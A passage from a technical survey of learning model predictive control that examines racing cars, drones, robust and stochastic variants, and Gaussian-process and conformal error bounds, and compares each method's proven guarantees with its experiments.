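Every step before the finish line costs 1, so all plans that don't reach the line have the same cost over their 12 steps, apart from a small penalty for changing the actions quickly. The controller therefore favors the plan whose end point has the shortest recorded time to the finish.

Nearness is measured only by distance along the track, so if the last two laps had passed an obstacle on different sides, the neighbours would come from both sides and their hull would cover the obstacle. A local hull therefore avoids unsafe averages only if the neighbours all lie on the same route, though the tracks in the experiment had no obstacles.

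Rosolia and Borrelli ran the controller on a one-tenth-scale car, on an oval and on an L-shaped track. For the first two laps, the car followed a path at a constant 1.2 m/s. Lap times, which are plotted but not listed, then fell until the car settled into a steady lap after 29 laps. By then it was cutting the curves, braking before them and accelerating out of them. Its sideways acceleration came close to 1 g, roughly the limit of the tyres' grip. Planning took less than 10 milliseconds on average, compared with 90 for an earlier version that approximated the safe set with polynomials.

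### Does the lap time never increase?

Rosolia and Borrelli write of this controller that "the race time does not increase at each iteration". They don't prove it, and their proof for linear systems doesn't apply:

| | Hull with proof | Racing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Model | exact | fitted to earlier laps |
| Dynamics | linear | nonlinear, linearised around the last plan |
| Stage cost | convex | 1 until the finish, then 0, which is not convex |
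| Terminal set | hull of all stored states | hull of 40 neighbours, chosen anew at each step |
| Start of a run | always the same state | the state in which the last lap ended |

Discarding old laps is harmless in itself, because the cost proof compares each lap only with the previous one, which is still stored. Choosing new neighbours at each step is riskier, because the fallback plan ends at a convex combination of the states that followed the old neighbours, and some of those states may not be among the new neighbours.

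The racing paper includes a remark about feasibility but no proof. If the system is linear, or a linear model describes it well over the local hull, some action leads from the end of the old plan to the estimated end of the new one. This supports the existence of a fallback plan but doesn't bound its cost. Lap times fell in tests of one car on two tracks, but no theorem guarantees that they would fall on another track.

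### Racing drones

*Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first LMPC controller on a real quadrotor did not improve consistently from lap to lap, even on a simple L-shaped course. The paper's own controller plans eight steps ahead at 30 Hz, uses a local hull of 20 stored states, and has to fly the drone through a series of gates in order.

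When the cost function included only time, the drone cut corners more and more. In simulation, its first lap took 23.24 seconds and the next three took 12.19, 10.04 and 7.31, but it missed two of the seven gates on the fourth lap, even though three complete laps were already stored. Zhao and colleagues then added a penalty for straying from the centreline, with a larger penalty near the gates. The drone got down to 9.64 seconds but still missed a gate on the following lap. The stored states were all on the inside of the corners, so the terminal set contained no states from which the drone could return to the centreline.

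To fix this, they copied the nearby stored states to the other side of the centreline and raised each copy's cost-to-go according to how far it had been moved. With both changes, the drone passed every gate on all ten laps and reached 8.47 seconds. This improved the measured reliability, but no drone has ever visited the copied states, so they lack the recorded path to the finish that had made the sampled safe set safe.

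On a real figure-eight course, Zhao and colleagues started the learning from laps by two other controllers: a simple one that followed the centreline, and MPCC++, a strong model-based racing controller, in three settings. The times are averages over eight trials.

| First lap flown by | First lap | Last lap | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centreline follower at 0.5 m/s | 17.09 s | 6.69 s | 60.85% |
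| MPCC++, cautious | 10.79 s | 7.51 s | 30.40% |
| MPCC++, medium | 7.62 s | 6.97 s | 8.53% |
| MPCC++, aggressive | 6.45 s | 6.06 s | 6.05% |

The final times differ because the learning ends in different local optima. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a better first lap can improve the final one. The fastest first lap led to the fastest last lap, but the slowest led to the second fastest, so first-lap speed is a poor predictor of last-lap speed.

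### A car that learns to drift

Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues (August 2026) used a local hull in *Vehicle Drift Emergence* to study how drifting arises. They simulated a 3.2 kg car on a slippery 80-metre track. The terminal set was the hull of 32 states, 16 from each of the last two accepted laps. The controller also limited how far the car could slide sideways and how fast it could turn. It relaxed these limits after each accepted lap and would have tightened them after a rejected one.

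The lap time fell from 49.95 seconds on the third lap to 25.50 on the twelfth. From the eleventh lap on, the car drifted through the critical corner, although the cost function had no term that rewarded drifting. With the sideslip angle limited to about 7 degrees, the same method reached 26.70 seconds. On surfaces with more grip, the car didn't drift and was slightly faster, at 25.10 to 25.25 seconds.

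Zhao and colleagues call their safe set "empirical" and state that it carries no rigorous guarantee of invariance. One reason is that a plan may end outside the hull, though it incurs a penalty. They also accept a lap even if the car leaves the track by up to 2 centimetres and the solver fails on up to 15% of the steps. The car and the controller used the same model, so the study provides no evidence about model error, and nobody has yet repeated it on a real vehicle.

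### Why the first good route wins

The drones' final times differ because a stored cost-to-go reflects how well the system followed a route, and it follows routes poorly in early runs. If the store contains a poor run on a good route and a decent run on a worse route, the plans end on the worse route, where the recorded costs are lower. Each new run lowers those costs further, while the recorded costs on the good route stay the same.

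In the test with one obstacle, Hashimoto and Hashimoto gave LMPC two initial runs, one passing above the obstacle in 45 steps and one passing below it in 50. In 20 iterations, no plan ended on the lower route. The controller shortened the upper route to 18 steps, although the lower route can be completed in 17.

Their method, MM-LMPC (for "multi-modal"), sorts the recorded runs by route and keeps a separate sampled safe set and terminal cost for each. Before each run it picks a route, and it stays with the set for that route until the run ends. Picking the route is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines and must divide the plays between the machine that has paid best and those that might pay better. MM-LMPC gives each route $m$ a score and picks the lowest:

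$$\hat c_m - \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\log (j+1)}{\max\{1, n_m\}}}.$$

Here $\hat c_m$ is the lowest cost so far on the route, $n_m$ is the number of times the controller has picked it, $j+1$ is the index of the next run, and $\kappa$ sets how much the controller explores. Suppose that before the 20th run, one route has a lowest cost of 24 after 17 runs and another has a lowest cost of 30 after 2. With $\kappa = 10$, the first route's score is 19.8 and the second's is 17.8, so the controller tries the second route again.

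This gives up part of the original guarantee. The cost still never rises within one route, provided that a run planned for a route is also sorted under it, but it may well rise when the controller switches routes. In the example, a run may cost up to 30 after one that cost 24.

The method's long-run guarantee depends on the version of the proof. The 2025 paper claims convergence to the best route, which can't be quite right, since its own proof shows that the controller returns to every route infinitely often. Hashimoto, Hashimoto and Kishida (2026), in *MM-LMPC*, prove only that the cost comes arbitrarily close to the best route's limit again and again. They also show that the total excess cost over that limit grows at most logarithmically with the number of runs. This bound assumes that there are finitely many routes and that the excess costs on each route add up to a finite amount. Each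 route's limit may be only a local optimum.

The new test has three obstacles and eight routes, one for each combination of passing above or below them. The most direct route had the longest first run, at 185 steps. Plain LMPC stayed on one route for all 30 iterations and reduced it from 111 steps to 24. MM-LMPC with separate safe sets reached 22 steps. A second version of MM-LMPC, which keeps one common set but penalizes plans that end on another route's states, reached 21 steps on the most direct route.

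These are the best results over a range of settings. The second version also needs a penalty size, and with $\kappa = 10$, several of the sizes tried did no better than plain LMPC. Both versions started with a successful run on each of the eight routes. The selection rule compares only stored routes, so a user who suspects there is a better route has to supply a first run along it, even if that run is slow.

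### Reusing data when the task changes

Old laps are not complete runs of a new track, but parts of them may still be useful. Task decomposition cuts recorded runs into subtasks, such as single corners, and reorders them to fit the new track. Hashimoto and Hashimoto describe the result as a safe set and a terminal cost for the new task. The recordings show how to get through each corner but not how to get from one to the next. If the car left one corner faster than it ever entered the next, the designer first has to find actions that connect the two. Otherwise, the set will contain states with no known way to the finish.

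## Disturbances: guarantees on the worst case or the average

Wind, bumps and slipping wheels make the same action lead to different states on different runs. For a linear system, the dynamics then read

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where the controller knows the matrices $A$ and $B$ but can't foresee the *disturbance* $w_t$, which may be any vector in a known, bounded set $\mathcal{W}$. A stored run reflects one particular series of disturbances, and under another series its actions lead to other states.

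When disturbances act on a system, a state can be unsafe even though a successful run visited it. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli, 2019) simulates the regulator from the earlier examples, with position and velocity limited to between −10 and 10 and a disturbance that shifts each of them by up to 0.1 per step. Suppose that on a successful run this system stood still at position 9.95 and a disturbance pushed it back to 9.9. Another disturbance at 9.95 could push it to 10.05, outside the limit, and no action could prevent this because the action changes only the velocity.

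Safety now requires a *robust control-invariant set*, a set $\mathcal{C}$ in which every state $x$ has an allowed action $u$ that keeps $Ax + Bu + w$ in $\mathcal{C}$ for every $w$ in $\mathcal{W}$. The goal must also be a set, because disturbances would push the system off any single point. Rosolia and colleagues use a small region $\mathcal{O}$ around the origin where a fixed rule $u = Kx$ can hold the system and the stage cost is zero.

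### Which cost a guarantee can cover

No controller can promise that each run will cost at most as much as the last, because the next run may simply meet worse disturbances. Take three invented controllers that face calm or gusty weather with equal probability:

| Controller | Cost in calm weather | Cost in gusts | Expected cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 9 | 15 | 12 | 15 |
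| C | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

If A runs on a calm day and B on a gusty one, the cost rises from 10 to 15, even though B has a lower cost than A in either weather. A guarantee can still cover a controller's cost without disturbances, its expected cost or its worst-case cost. Lowering one of these can raise another. For example, replacing B with C lowers the worst-case cost but raises the expected cost.

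### Storing policies along with states

In the robust method, the controller plans a series of *policies* instead of a series of actions. A policy assigns an action to each state to which the disturbances might have led. Under the planned policies, the states the system could occupy after $k$ steps form the *robust reachable set* $\mathcal{R}_{t\to t+k}$. The computer stores these sets for every plan made during the run, along with the states the system actually visited:

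$$\mathcal{CS}^j = \mathrm{conv}\Big(\bigcup_{t}\bigcup_{k=0}^{N} \mathcal{R}_{t\to t+k}(x^j_t)\ \cup\ \mathcal{CS}^{j-1}\Big), \qquad \mathcal{CS}^0 = \mathcal{O}.$$

The safe set must be larger than the hull of the visited states, because a disturbance can push the system sideways out of that hull. In the larger set, the system moves from each reachable set into the next, and the last reachable set in each plan lies inside $\mathcal{CS}^{j-1}$.

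It is enough to store the corners $v_i$ of the reachable sets and the action $u_i$ that the policy assigns to each. For a state $x = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$, the controller blends these actions with the same weights, as in the disturbance-free hull:

$$Ax + Bu + w = \sum_i \lambda_i (A v_i + B u_i + w).$$

Every term in brackets lies in $\mathcal{CS}^j$ whatever the disturbance, so the set is robust control-invariant and the blended actions form a *safe policy* for it.

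The shift-and-append proof needs one more change, because the fallback plan, though safe, may not be among the plans the optimiser can choose. For speed, the optimiser searches only among policies that respond linearly to past disturbances, and the safe policy may not be one of them. Rosolia and colleagues therefore solve $N+1$ versions of each planning problem, each switching to the safe policy at a different step, and use the solution with the lowest cost. With this change, they prove that a plan exists at every step and that the system satisfies its constraints under every allowed disturbance.

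The number of corners grows exponentially with the horizon. If $\mathcal{W}$ has four corners, each time step of a run adds 21 stored points for a horizon of three and 349,525 for a horizon of ten. Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (*Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems*, 2025) avoid this by giving every reachable set the same shape and storing only its centre and size. They increase each stage cost by a margin that grows with the size of the set, and prove a bound on the cost of the disturbed run. Their method also handles unknown constants in $A$ and $B$.

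### The bound that cannot rise, and the table of costs

In the method of Rosolia and colleagues, the constraints hold in the worst case, but the guarantee on cost is weaker. The terminal cost of each corner is its stage cost plus the terminal cost of the state that would follow *without* a disturbance. If $\bar J^j$ is the cost of a run on which no disturbance occurs, the theorem states that

$$\bar J^j(x_0) \le Q^{j-1}(x_0), \qquad Q^{j}(x) \le Q^{j-1}(x),$$

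for any start $x_0$ in $\mathcal{CS}^{j-1}$. The quantity that can't rise is thus an upper bound on the disturbance-free cost. The theorem bounds neither the worst-case cost nor the expected cost. For disturbed runs, Rosolia and colleagues prove only that the distance from the goal set stays below the sum of two terms, one that fades with time and one that depends on the largest disturbance so far.

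In the numerical example, the system started at rest at position 5.656, and the predictive controller used a horizon of three. A deliberately suboptimal robust controller supplied the initial data.

| Iteration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without disturbances | 863.4245 | 827.9588 | 827.9380 | 827.9371 | 827.9371 |

The cost fell by 4.1%, with almost all of the decrease in the first iteration. The system ran without disturbances in these iterations, so the table doesn't show what the cost would be with them.

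A second test did include them. Over 12 iterations, the controller started from states further and further out, and the safe set grew until it reached the limits on the state. Rosolia and colleagues then picked 1,000 random starts in the final set and applied the safe policy without any planning, and it reached the goal set every time. Its average cost was 80, against 77.1 for the full controller, but it computed an action in 5 milliseconds instead of 4.6 seconds. An operator with a slow computer could do the learning offline and then use the safe policy to control the system.

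### Building the set from noisy runs

A theorem about the worst-case cost itself comes from Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*. Here the safe set contains every state that an earlier controller might have reached from its start under any disturbances, and the terminal cost builds on the worst-case cost-to-go of that controller $\pi^j$,

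$$L^j(x) = \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \big[h(x,\pi^j(x)) + L^j(Ax + B\pi^j(x) + w)\big].$$

Because the system is linear, the controller can again use every point in the hull. It picks the plan with the lowest worst-case cost, and the first steps of the previous controller's policy are always among the candidates. If two successive iterations start from the same state, the worst-case cost of the second is therefore no higher than that of the first. Of the invented controllers above, C could replace B, but not the other way around.

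The exact sets and worst-case costs are hard to compute, so the practical version estimates them from simulations with random disturbances, called *roll-outs*. For each time step, it takes the hull of the states the roll-outs had reached by then. It then fits a plane as closely as possible to the realised costs-to-go from those states, without letting the plane pass below any of them.

Such a hull lies inside the true reachable set, because a limited number of roll-outs misses the most extreme series of disturbances. Rosolia and Borrelli measured how often this matters, with 1,000 fresh simulations for each set:

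| Roll-outs used to build the set | Cases in which the system left the set | Cases in which the cost inequality failed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4.3% |

Leaving the set removes the fallback plan that the proof relies on, though it does not by itself break a constraint. The paper does not specify how many roll-outs would be enough, and it leaves a bound on the probability of failure to future work. The worst-case theorem holds for the exact sets, but the only evidence for sets built from 1,000 roll-outs is the measured rates for one system with two state variables.

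With 1,000 roll-outs per iteration, the controller extended its starting position from −2.00 to −9.90 within five iterations and stayed there. A system at rest cannot safely start any further out, because a single disturbance could carry it past −10. In a separate test with a fixed start, the worst cost among the roll-outs fell and then settled to within 0.7%.

### Expected cost for nonlinear systems

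*ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) allows any known dynamics $x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t,w_t)$, with disturbances drawn from a known distribution on a bounded set. The constraints must still hold for every disturbance, but the controller minimises the expected cost. The safe set is the union of the reachable sets of all earlier controllers, without taking a convex hull, so the dynamics need not be linear and the constraints need not be convex. The terminal cost at a state is the lowest expected cost-to-go from that state under any earlier controller.

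The theorem says that the expected cost from a fixed start never rises. With $P^j$ now standing for the expected planned cost, the proof has the same middle term as in the deterministic case:

$$J^{\pi^{j-1}}(x_S) \ \ge\ P^j(x_S) \ \ge\ J^{\pi^j}(x_S).$$

Both inequalities hold for the same reasons as before, with earlier policies in place of recorded actions. The theorem assumes an exact solution of the planning problem, which Thananjeyan and colleagues describe as typically intractable. Their software solves a different problem:

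| | Theorem | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | policies that respond to disturbances | fixed sequences of actions |
| Terminal set | all reachable states | states within a chosen distance of a state from the roll-outs, five per iteration |
| Terminal cost | exact expected cost-to-go | average estimate from five neural networks |
| Constraints | hold for every disturbance | a penalty of 100 million for a forbidden state and 1 million for a plan that ends outside the terminal set |

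The software plans with the *cross-entropy method*. In the navigation test, it draws 400 random action sequences, simulates each one, shifts the sampling distribution towards the 40 with the lowest cost, and repeats this five times.

In simulation, a point mass had to steer around an obstacle to a goal 50 units away, and each step had a cost of 1. The demonstrations took 42.58 steps on average, and the learned controller took about 20. For an arm with seven joints, the average fell from 37.77 steps to about 18. Neither system violated a constraint during learning.

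ABC stands for "adjustable boundary conditions", because the method can also move the start and the goal. It moves the start outwards through states from which all sampled trajectories return to the safe set. For a new goal, it reuses the stored runs that pass through the new goal region, cutting each one off there. In one test, the point mass had demonstrations from position (−25, 0) and learned within 16 iterations to start near (−60, −20). Its average cost from almost the same start was 21.0 steps at iteration 16 and 22.4 at iteration 20. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since an average over five runs can rise by chance when the expected cost does not. For the same reason, an operator can't confirm the guarantee from a handful of runs.

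### SIT-LMPC: searching over penalty weights

A fixed penalty is hard to choose. If it is too high, the car drives timidly, and if it is too low, it leaves the track. *SIT-LMPC* searches for suitable penalties at every time step. It samples many action sequences, simulates them and gives each one the cost

$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big(h(x_k,u_k) + \lambda_1 d_{\mathcal{X}}(x_k)\big) + V(x_T) + \lambda_2 d_{\mathcal{CS}}(x_T),$$

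where $d_{\mathcal{X}}$ and $d_{\mathcal{CS}}$ are the distances to the allowed states and to the terminal set, both zero inside, and $V$ is the learned terminal cost. The plan is a weighted average of all the sequences, with weights proportional to $e^{-S/\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$, two sequences that cost 10 and 12 would get weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

The controller computes such an average for many random pairs $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)$, reusing the same simulated trajectories. It discards every pair whose averaged plan breaks a constraint in the model, since the average of two safe plans may run into an obstacle. From the remaining pairs, it picks the one whose plan has the lowest cost. If no pair passes, the controller picks the plan with the smallest total violation and carries out its first action anyway.

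The value function $V$ is the mean of samples from a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a learned distribution. Here, the network learns the distribution of the cost-to-go at each state.

The paper states the constraints as conditions that must hold with probability 1, but it contains no theorem or proof that the algorithm meets them. Nor does the ABC-LMPC theorem carry over, for several reasons:

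- The terminal set is the convex hull of visited states, which need not be invariant when there are disturbances or the dynamics are nonlinear.
- Only successful runs enter the data. A state from which half of all runs crash can still enter the set through the other half.
- The network trains on all successful runs together, so its mean mixes slow early laps with recent ones. The proof needs the expected cost of the best earlier controller.

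The controller aims for a low expected cost, but no quantity provably can't rise.

The experiments are more favourable. On a simulated race car with seven state variables and noise in both measurements and actions, *SIT-LMPC* stayed on the track for all 150 iterations. ABC-LMPC often crashed about halfway through, and the original LMPC never completed more than five iterations. The paper attributes ABC-LMPC's crashes mainly to choosing the single lowest-cost sampled trajectory, which may pass so close to the edge that a little noise pushes the car off. Versions of SIT-LMPC that used the cross-entropy method also failed. The 150 iterations are good evidence against frequent crashes but not against rare ones, since a car with a 2% chance of crashing in each iteration would still complete 150 in a row about one time in twenty.

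The last test used a one-fifth-scale car on grass, with a controller that replanned more than 100 times a second. The first lap, at a reference speed of 2 m/s along the centreline, took 52.13 seconds. The average speed then rose by 75% to 3.5 m/s, and the paper reports that the car remained safe. ABC-LMPC did not converge without crashing, and SIT-LMPC's lap time was 31.43% lower. The parameters of the car's model were not entirely accurate, so SIT-LMPC had to handle errors in the dynamics as well as noise.

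## Keeping within constraints when the dynamics are learned

Model error makes predictions inaccurate, as a gust of wind does, so a designer could treat it as a disturbance and use the robust methods. The set $\mathcal{W}$ would then have to cover the largest error in any state. This would make the controller far too cautious, because model error, unlike a gust, is the same whenever the system takes the same action in the same state. A controller that records its errors can predict later ones and needs a wide margin only where it has little data.

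The usual starting point splits the dynamics into two parts:

$$x_{t+1} = f_0(x_t,u_t) + g(x_t,u_t),$$

where $f_0$ is a rough model from physics and $g$ is its unknown error. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, showed how a controller can satisfy its constraints while it learns $g$. It predicts a region for each future state instead of a point. It accepts a plan only if every region satisfies the constraints and the last one lies in a set where a known controller is safe. As data accumulate, the regions shrink and the system can venture further from that set.

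### From recorded errors to an error bound

Recorded errors are no guide to unvisited states unless $g$ changes gradually. A *Gaussian process* builds this in through a *kernel* $k(z,z')$, which specifies how closely the errors at two state-action pairs $z$ and $z'$ resemble each other. A common choice is $e^{-|z-z'|^2/2}$, which is 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. From a list $y$ of recorded errors, measured with noise of standard deviation $s$, the process yields a mean and a standard deviation for $g$ at every $z$:

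$$\mu(z) = k(z)^{\top}(K + s^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(z) = k(z,z) - k(z)^{\top}(K+s^2I)^{-1}k(z).$$

The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between the recorded pairs, and the vector $k(z)$ holds the kernel values between $z$ and each recorded pair. The mean is a weighted sum of the recorded errors. The standard deviation depends on where the recorded pairs lie but not on the recorded errors.

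Suppose the only recorded error is 0.5, at $z = 0$, with $s = 0.1$:

| $z$ | Mean $\mu$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Region $\mu \pm 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −1.29 to 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 to 2.01 |

A safety proof needs a factor $\beta$ for which the *model error bound*

$$|g(z)-\mu(z)| \le \beta\,\sigma(z)$$

holds for all $z$ and at all times together, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a formula for $\beta$ that a computer can evaluate. If the noise is normally distributed and the Gaussian process uses its true standard deviation $s$, the formula becomes

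$$\beta = B + \sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(I + K/s^2)}{\delta}}.$$

The second term allows for noise in the data. For the single measurement above and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 3.9.

The first term, $B$, is an upper limit on the *norm* of $g$, which measures how rough the function is relative to the kernel. With the kernel above, a function that falls from 0.5 to −0.5 has a norm of at least 1.1 if it falls over a distance of 1, and at least 10 if it falls over a distance of 0.1. The designer has to choose $B$ because the data don't determine it. With $B = 1$, the factor $\beta$ is 4.9, and the valid regions are about two and a half times as wide as those in the table.

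### Regions that grow along a plan

After one step the controller knows only a region for the state, and the next prediction has to start from every state in it. Koller and colleagues enclose each region in an ellipsoid. They use a linear approximation of $f_0$ to move and stretch the ellipsoid, and then enlarge it by a margin that covers

$$\beta\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}L_0 r^2 + L_g r$$

in each state variable, where $r$ is the largest distance from the centre of the old ellipsoid to its edge. The first term covers the uncertainty about $g$ at the centre, and the second covers the error of the linear approximation. The third is there because $g$ may differ between the centre and the edge. The constants $L_0$ and $L_g$ limit how fast the slope of $f_0$ and the value of $g$ can change.

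Take a system with one state variable and $f_0(x,u) = x + u$, so that $L_0 = 0$. Let $\beta\sigma$ be 0.1 everywhere and $L_g$ be 0.2. The radius of the region then grows as follows:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Actions with feedback | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

In the second row, the controller plans feedback policies, as the robust methods do, and each policy cancels half of the state's deviation from the centre of the region. If the limit on $x$ is 10, the centre of the fourth region must stay below 9.46 with fixed actions and below 9.74 with feedback. The corrections use up part of the permitted action range, so the planner must also check the actions against their limits.

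The last region must lie inside a set $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ in which a fixed *backup policy* can keep the system forever. The designer supplies both the set and the policy. For a car, the backup policy might drive slowly in the middle of the lane. If the optimiser finds no new plan at the next step, the controller continues with the old plan and switches to the backup policy when that plan ends. This is the shift-and-append argument again, except that Koller and colleagues only need the old plan to remain safe and don't prove that the planning problem stays feasible.

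The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system never violates a constraint if it starts in $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$, the norm of $g$ is at most $B$, the controller uses the $\beta$ that follows from $B$, and the backup policy works as assumed. The risk $\delta$ applies to the whole period of operation, not to each step, because the error bound holds simultaneously for all states and times. The theorem covers only the constraints the designer has listed, and it doesn't bound the cost. It also assumes that noise affects the measurements used for learning but not the system's motion, so a disturbance such as wind would require a further margin.

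In the 2018 experiments, a controller had to gather data about the dynamics of a simulated pendulum without letting it fall over. The motor was too weak to bring the pendulum back from large angles, and $f_0$ had the wrong mass and no friction. The controller started with 25 measurements from inside the safe set and then chose the most informative of the states from which it could plan a safe return.

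With one-step plans, the controller could explore only the immediate surroundings of the safe set. With five-step plans, the last region was often too large to fit inside the safe set. The controller gathered the most information with four-step plans. When it also planned a second, longer route for exploration, it gathered more information at every plan length except one step. The second route needs no error bound because the controller carries out only its first action, which is also the first action of a plan with a safe return.

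### Enlarging the safe set itself

In that method the set $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ never changes. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues had already found a way to enlarge the safe set as the model improves, in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They use a *Lyapunov function* $v(x)$, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like the height above the bottom of a bowl. If every step from every state with $v(x) \le c$ lowers $v$, the system never leaves this set of states and converges to the goal.

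With a learned model, the next value of $v$ is uncertain. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore require a decrease even in the worst case that the error bound permits:

$$v(\mu(x,u)) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u) < v(x) - m.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ refer to the whole next state, $L_v$ limits the slope of $v$, and the margin $m$ is needed because a computer can check only a grid of states. Suppose $v(x) = 1$, the predicted next value is 0.7 and $m$ is 0.05. With an error term of 0.2, the worst case is 0.9 and the state passes, but an error term of 0.4 raises the worst case to 1.1 and the state fails. More data shrink $\sigma$, so more states pass and the limit $c$ can rise. The algorithm adjusts the policy at the same time to make $c$ as large as possible.

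They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every set obtained this way lies in the true region from which the policy reaches the goal. Their conditions include a valid $\beta$, a suitable function $v$ and an initial policy that is safe near the goal. In simulation, they improved a neural network that balanced a pendulum, and the pendulum never fell. The grid restricts the method to small systems. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum with two state variables has 10,000 grid points, and the racing car with six would have a trillion.

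### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

As Fiedler and colleagues explain, the probability $1-\delta$ refers to the noise in the data, while the unknown function is fixed. A $\delta$ of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean that 99 in 100 machines will be safe. If $g$ is rougher than $B$ allows, the theorem provides no probability guarantee.

In the example with one measurement, suppose the true error falls from 0.5 at $z=0$ to −0.5 at $z = 0.1$. With $B = 1$, the region at $z = 0.1$ runs from −0.20 to 1.18 and excludes the true value. With $B = 11$, it runs from −1.60 to 2.59, which includes the true value but is so wide that a controller might never leave its initial safe set.

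In their simulations, Koller and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2, following the 2017 paper, because the theoretical value can be overly cautious. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover these simulations. Fiedler and colleagues found the same practice throughout the neighbouring field of *safe Bayesian optimisation*, in which an algorithm tries out settings of a machine one at a time and must avoid any whose performance falls below a threshold. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, relies on the same kind of error bound. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical $\beta$ with a rule of thumb and so lost its guarantee. The papers they cite include a later one by Koller.

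Part of this is easy to fix, because the formula for $\beta$ above often gives regions not much wider than the usual rules of thumb. The norm bound $B$ is a harder problem. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) states that there is currently no known way to derive it from what engineers typically know about a machine. The paper also reports significant safety violations in numerical experiments with invalid bounds, and concludes that algorithms which depend on $B$ can't currently ensure safety in practice.

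Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety instead on a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how steeply the function can change. Suppose a setting scores 5, the noise is at most 0.5, the threshold is 3 and $L$ is 2. The true score is then at least 4.5, so every setting within 0.75 of it is safe. The Gaussian process still helps choose which safe setting to try next, but an error in it can no longer make an unsafe setting look safe. The designer must still know $L$, though a limit on steepness is easier than a norm to relate to a physical machine.

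Other papers try to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does so during the optimisation and assumes only that the norm exists, not that an upper bound on it is known. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. The overestimate is necessary because a smooth curve through the data generally has a smaller norm than the true function. But a finite set of measurements cannot rule out a narrow drop between them, so any such estimate needs a further assumption about the unsampled parts of the function.

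### Learning online: two simulated processes

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, combine a linear model with a Gaussian process that learns while the system runs. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, they require a Lyapunov function to decrease even under the worst permitted error. They look only one step ahead, which avoids the growing regions and means solving only a small quadratic program at each step.

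Their first test was a simulated system with two state variables. The table shows how often the true error fell within the model's 95% intervals:

| Update | Data points | True error inside the 95% intervals | Mean standard deviation | Size of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 37% | 0.177 | 3,993 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.117 | 4,958 |
| 12 | 3,400 | 100% | 0.052 | 5,098 |

The safe set grew by 27.7%, and the system never violated a constraint. But over the first three updates, the intervals that should have contained 95% of the true errors contained only 37%. The safe set was unreliable at that stage, and the fact that no violations occurred in those updates doesn't show that the error bound held.

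In a separate comparison on one data set, the intervals contained 34% of the true errors with the common kernel used above, 74.5% with a rougher kernel, and 100% with a quadratic one. The quadratic kernel had exactly the right form because the true error was the square of a state variable. An engineer who doesn't know the form of the error can still check the intervals against fresh data, and Tonini and colleagues recommend widening them if they contain too few of the true errors.

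The second test had three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. One level fell to 44.8% without the safety condition, but none left the band in about 2,000 seconds with it. The full Gaussian process took 66.5 seconds per prediction, too long for a controller that acts every second. An approximation took about 0.03 seconds. Its intervals contained about 94% of the true errors on average, but only 83% for the second tank.

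The guarantee has two further gaps. When no action satisfies the safety condition, the controller relaxes the condition at a penalty, and the theorem doesn't cover that step. Tonini and colleagues also describe their guarantees as stepwise, and they don't account for the risk that builds up over a run. For the tanks they used a risk level of 0.06. If that applies to each step, the summed risk exceeds 1 after 17 seconds, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. To keep the total at 0.06 over 2,000 steps, the risk at each step could be only 0.00003.

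### Error bounds that adjust to past mistakes

*Conformal prediction* does without a kernel and a norm bound. It sets the size of an error bound by how often earlier bounds failed. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, apply it to a model that keeps changing during operation. After each prediction, they compare the observed error $S$ with the bound $q$ and update

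$$q \leftarrow \begin{cases} q + \eta\,(1-\alpha) & \text{if } S > q,\\ q - \eta\,\alpha & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a target failure rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the bound rises by $0.9\,\eta$ after each failure and falls by $0.1\,\eta$ after each success, so it can stay steady only if there are nine successes for every failure. This works for any sequence of errors that stays below some finite limit.

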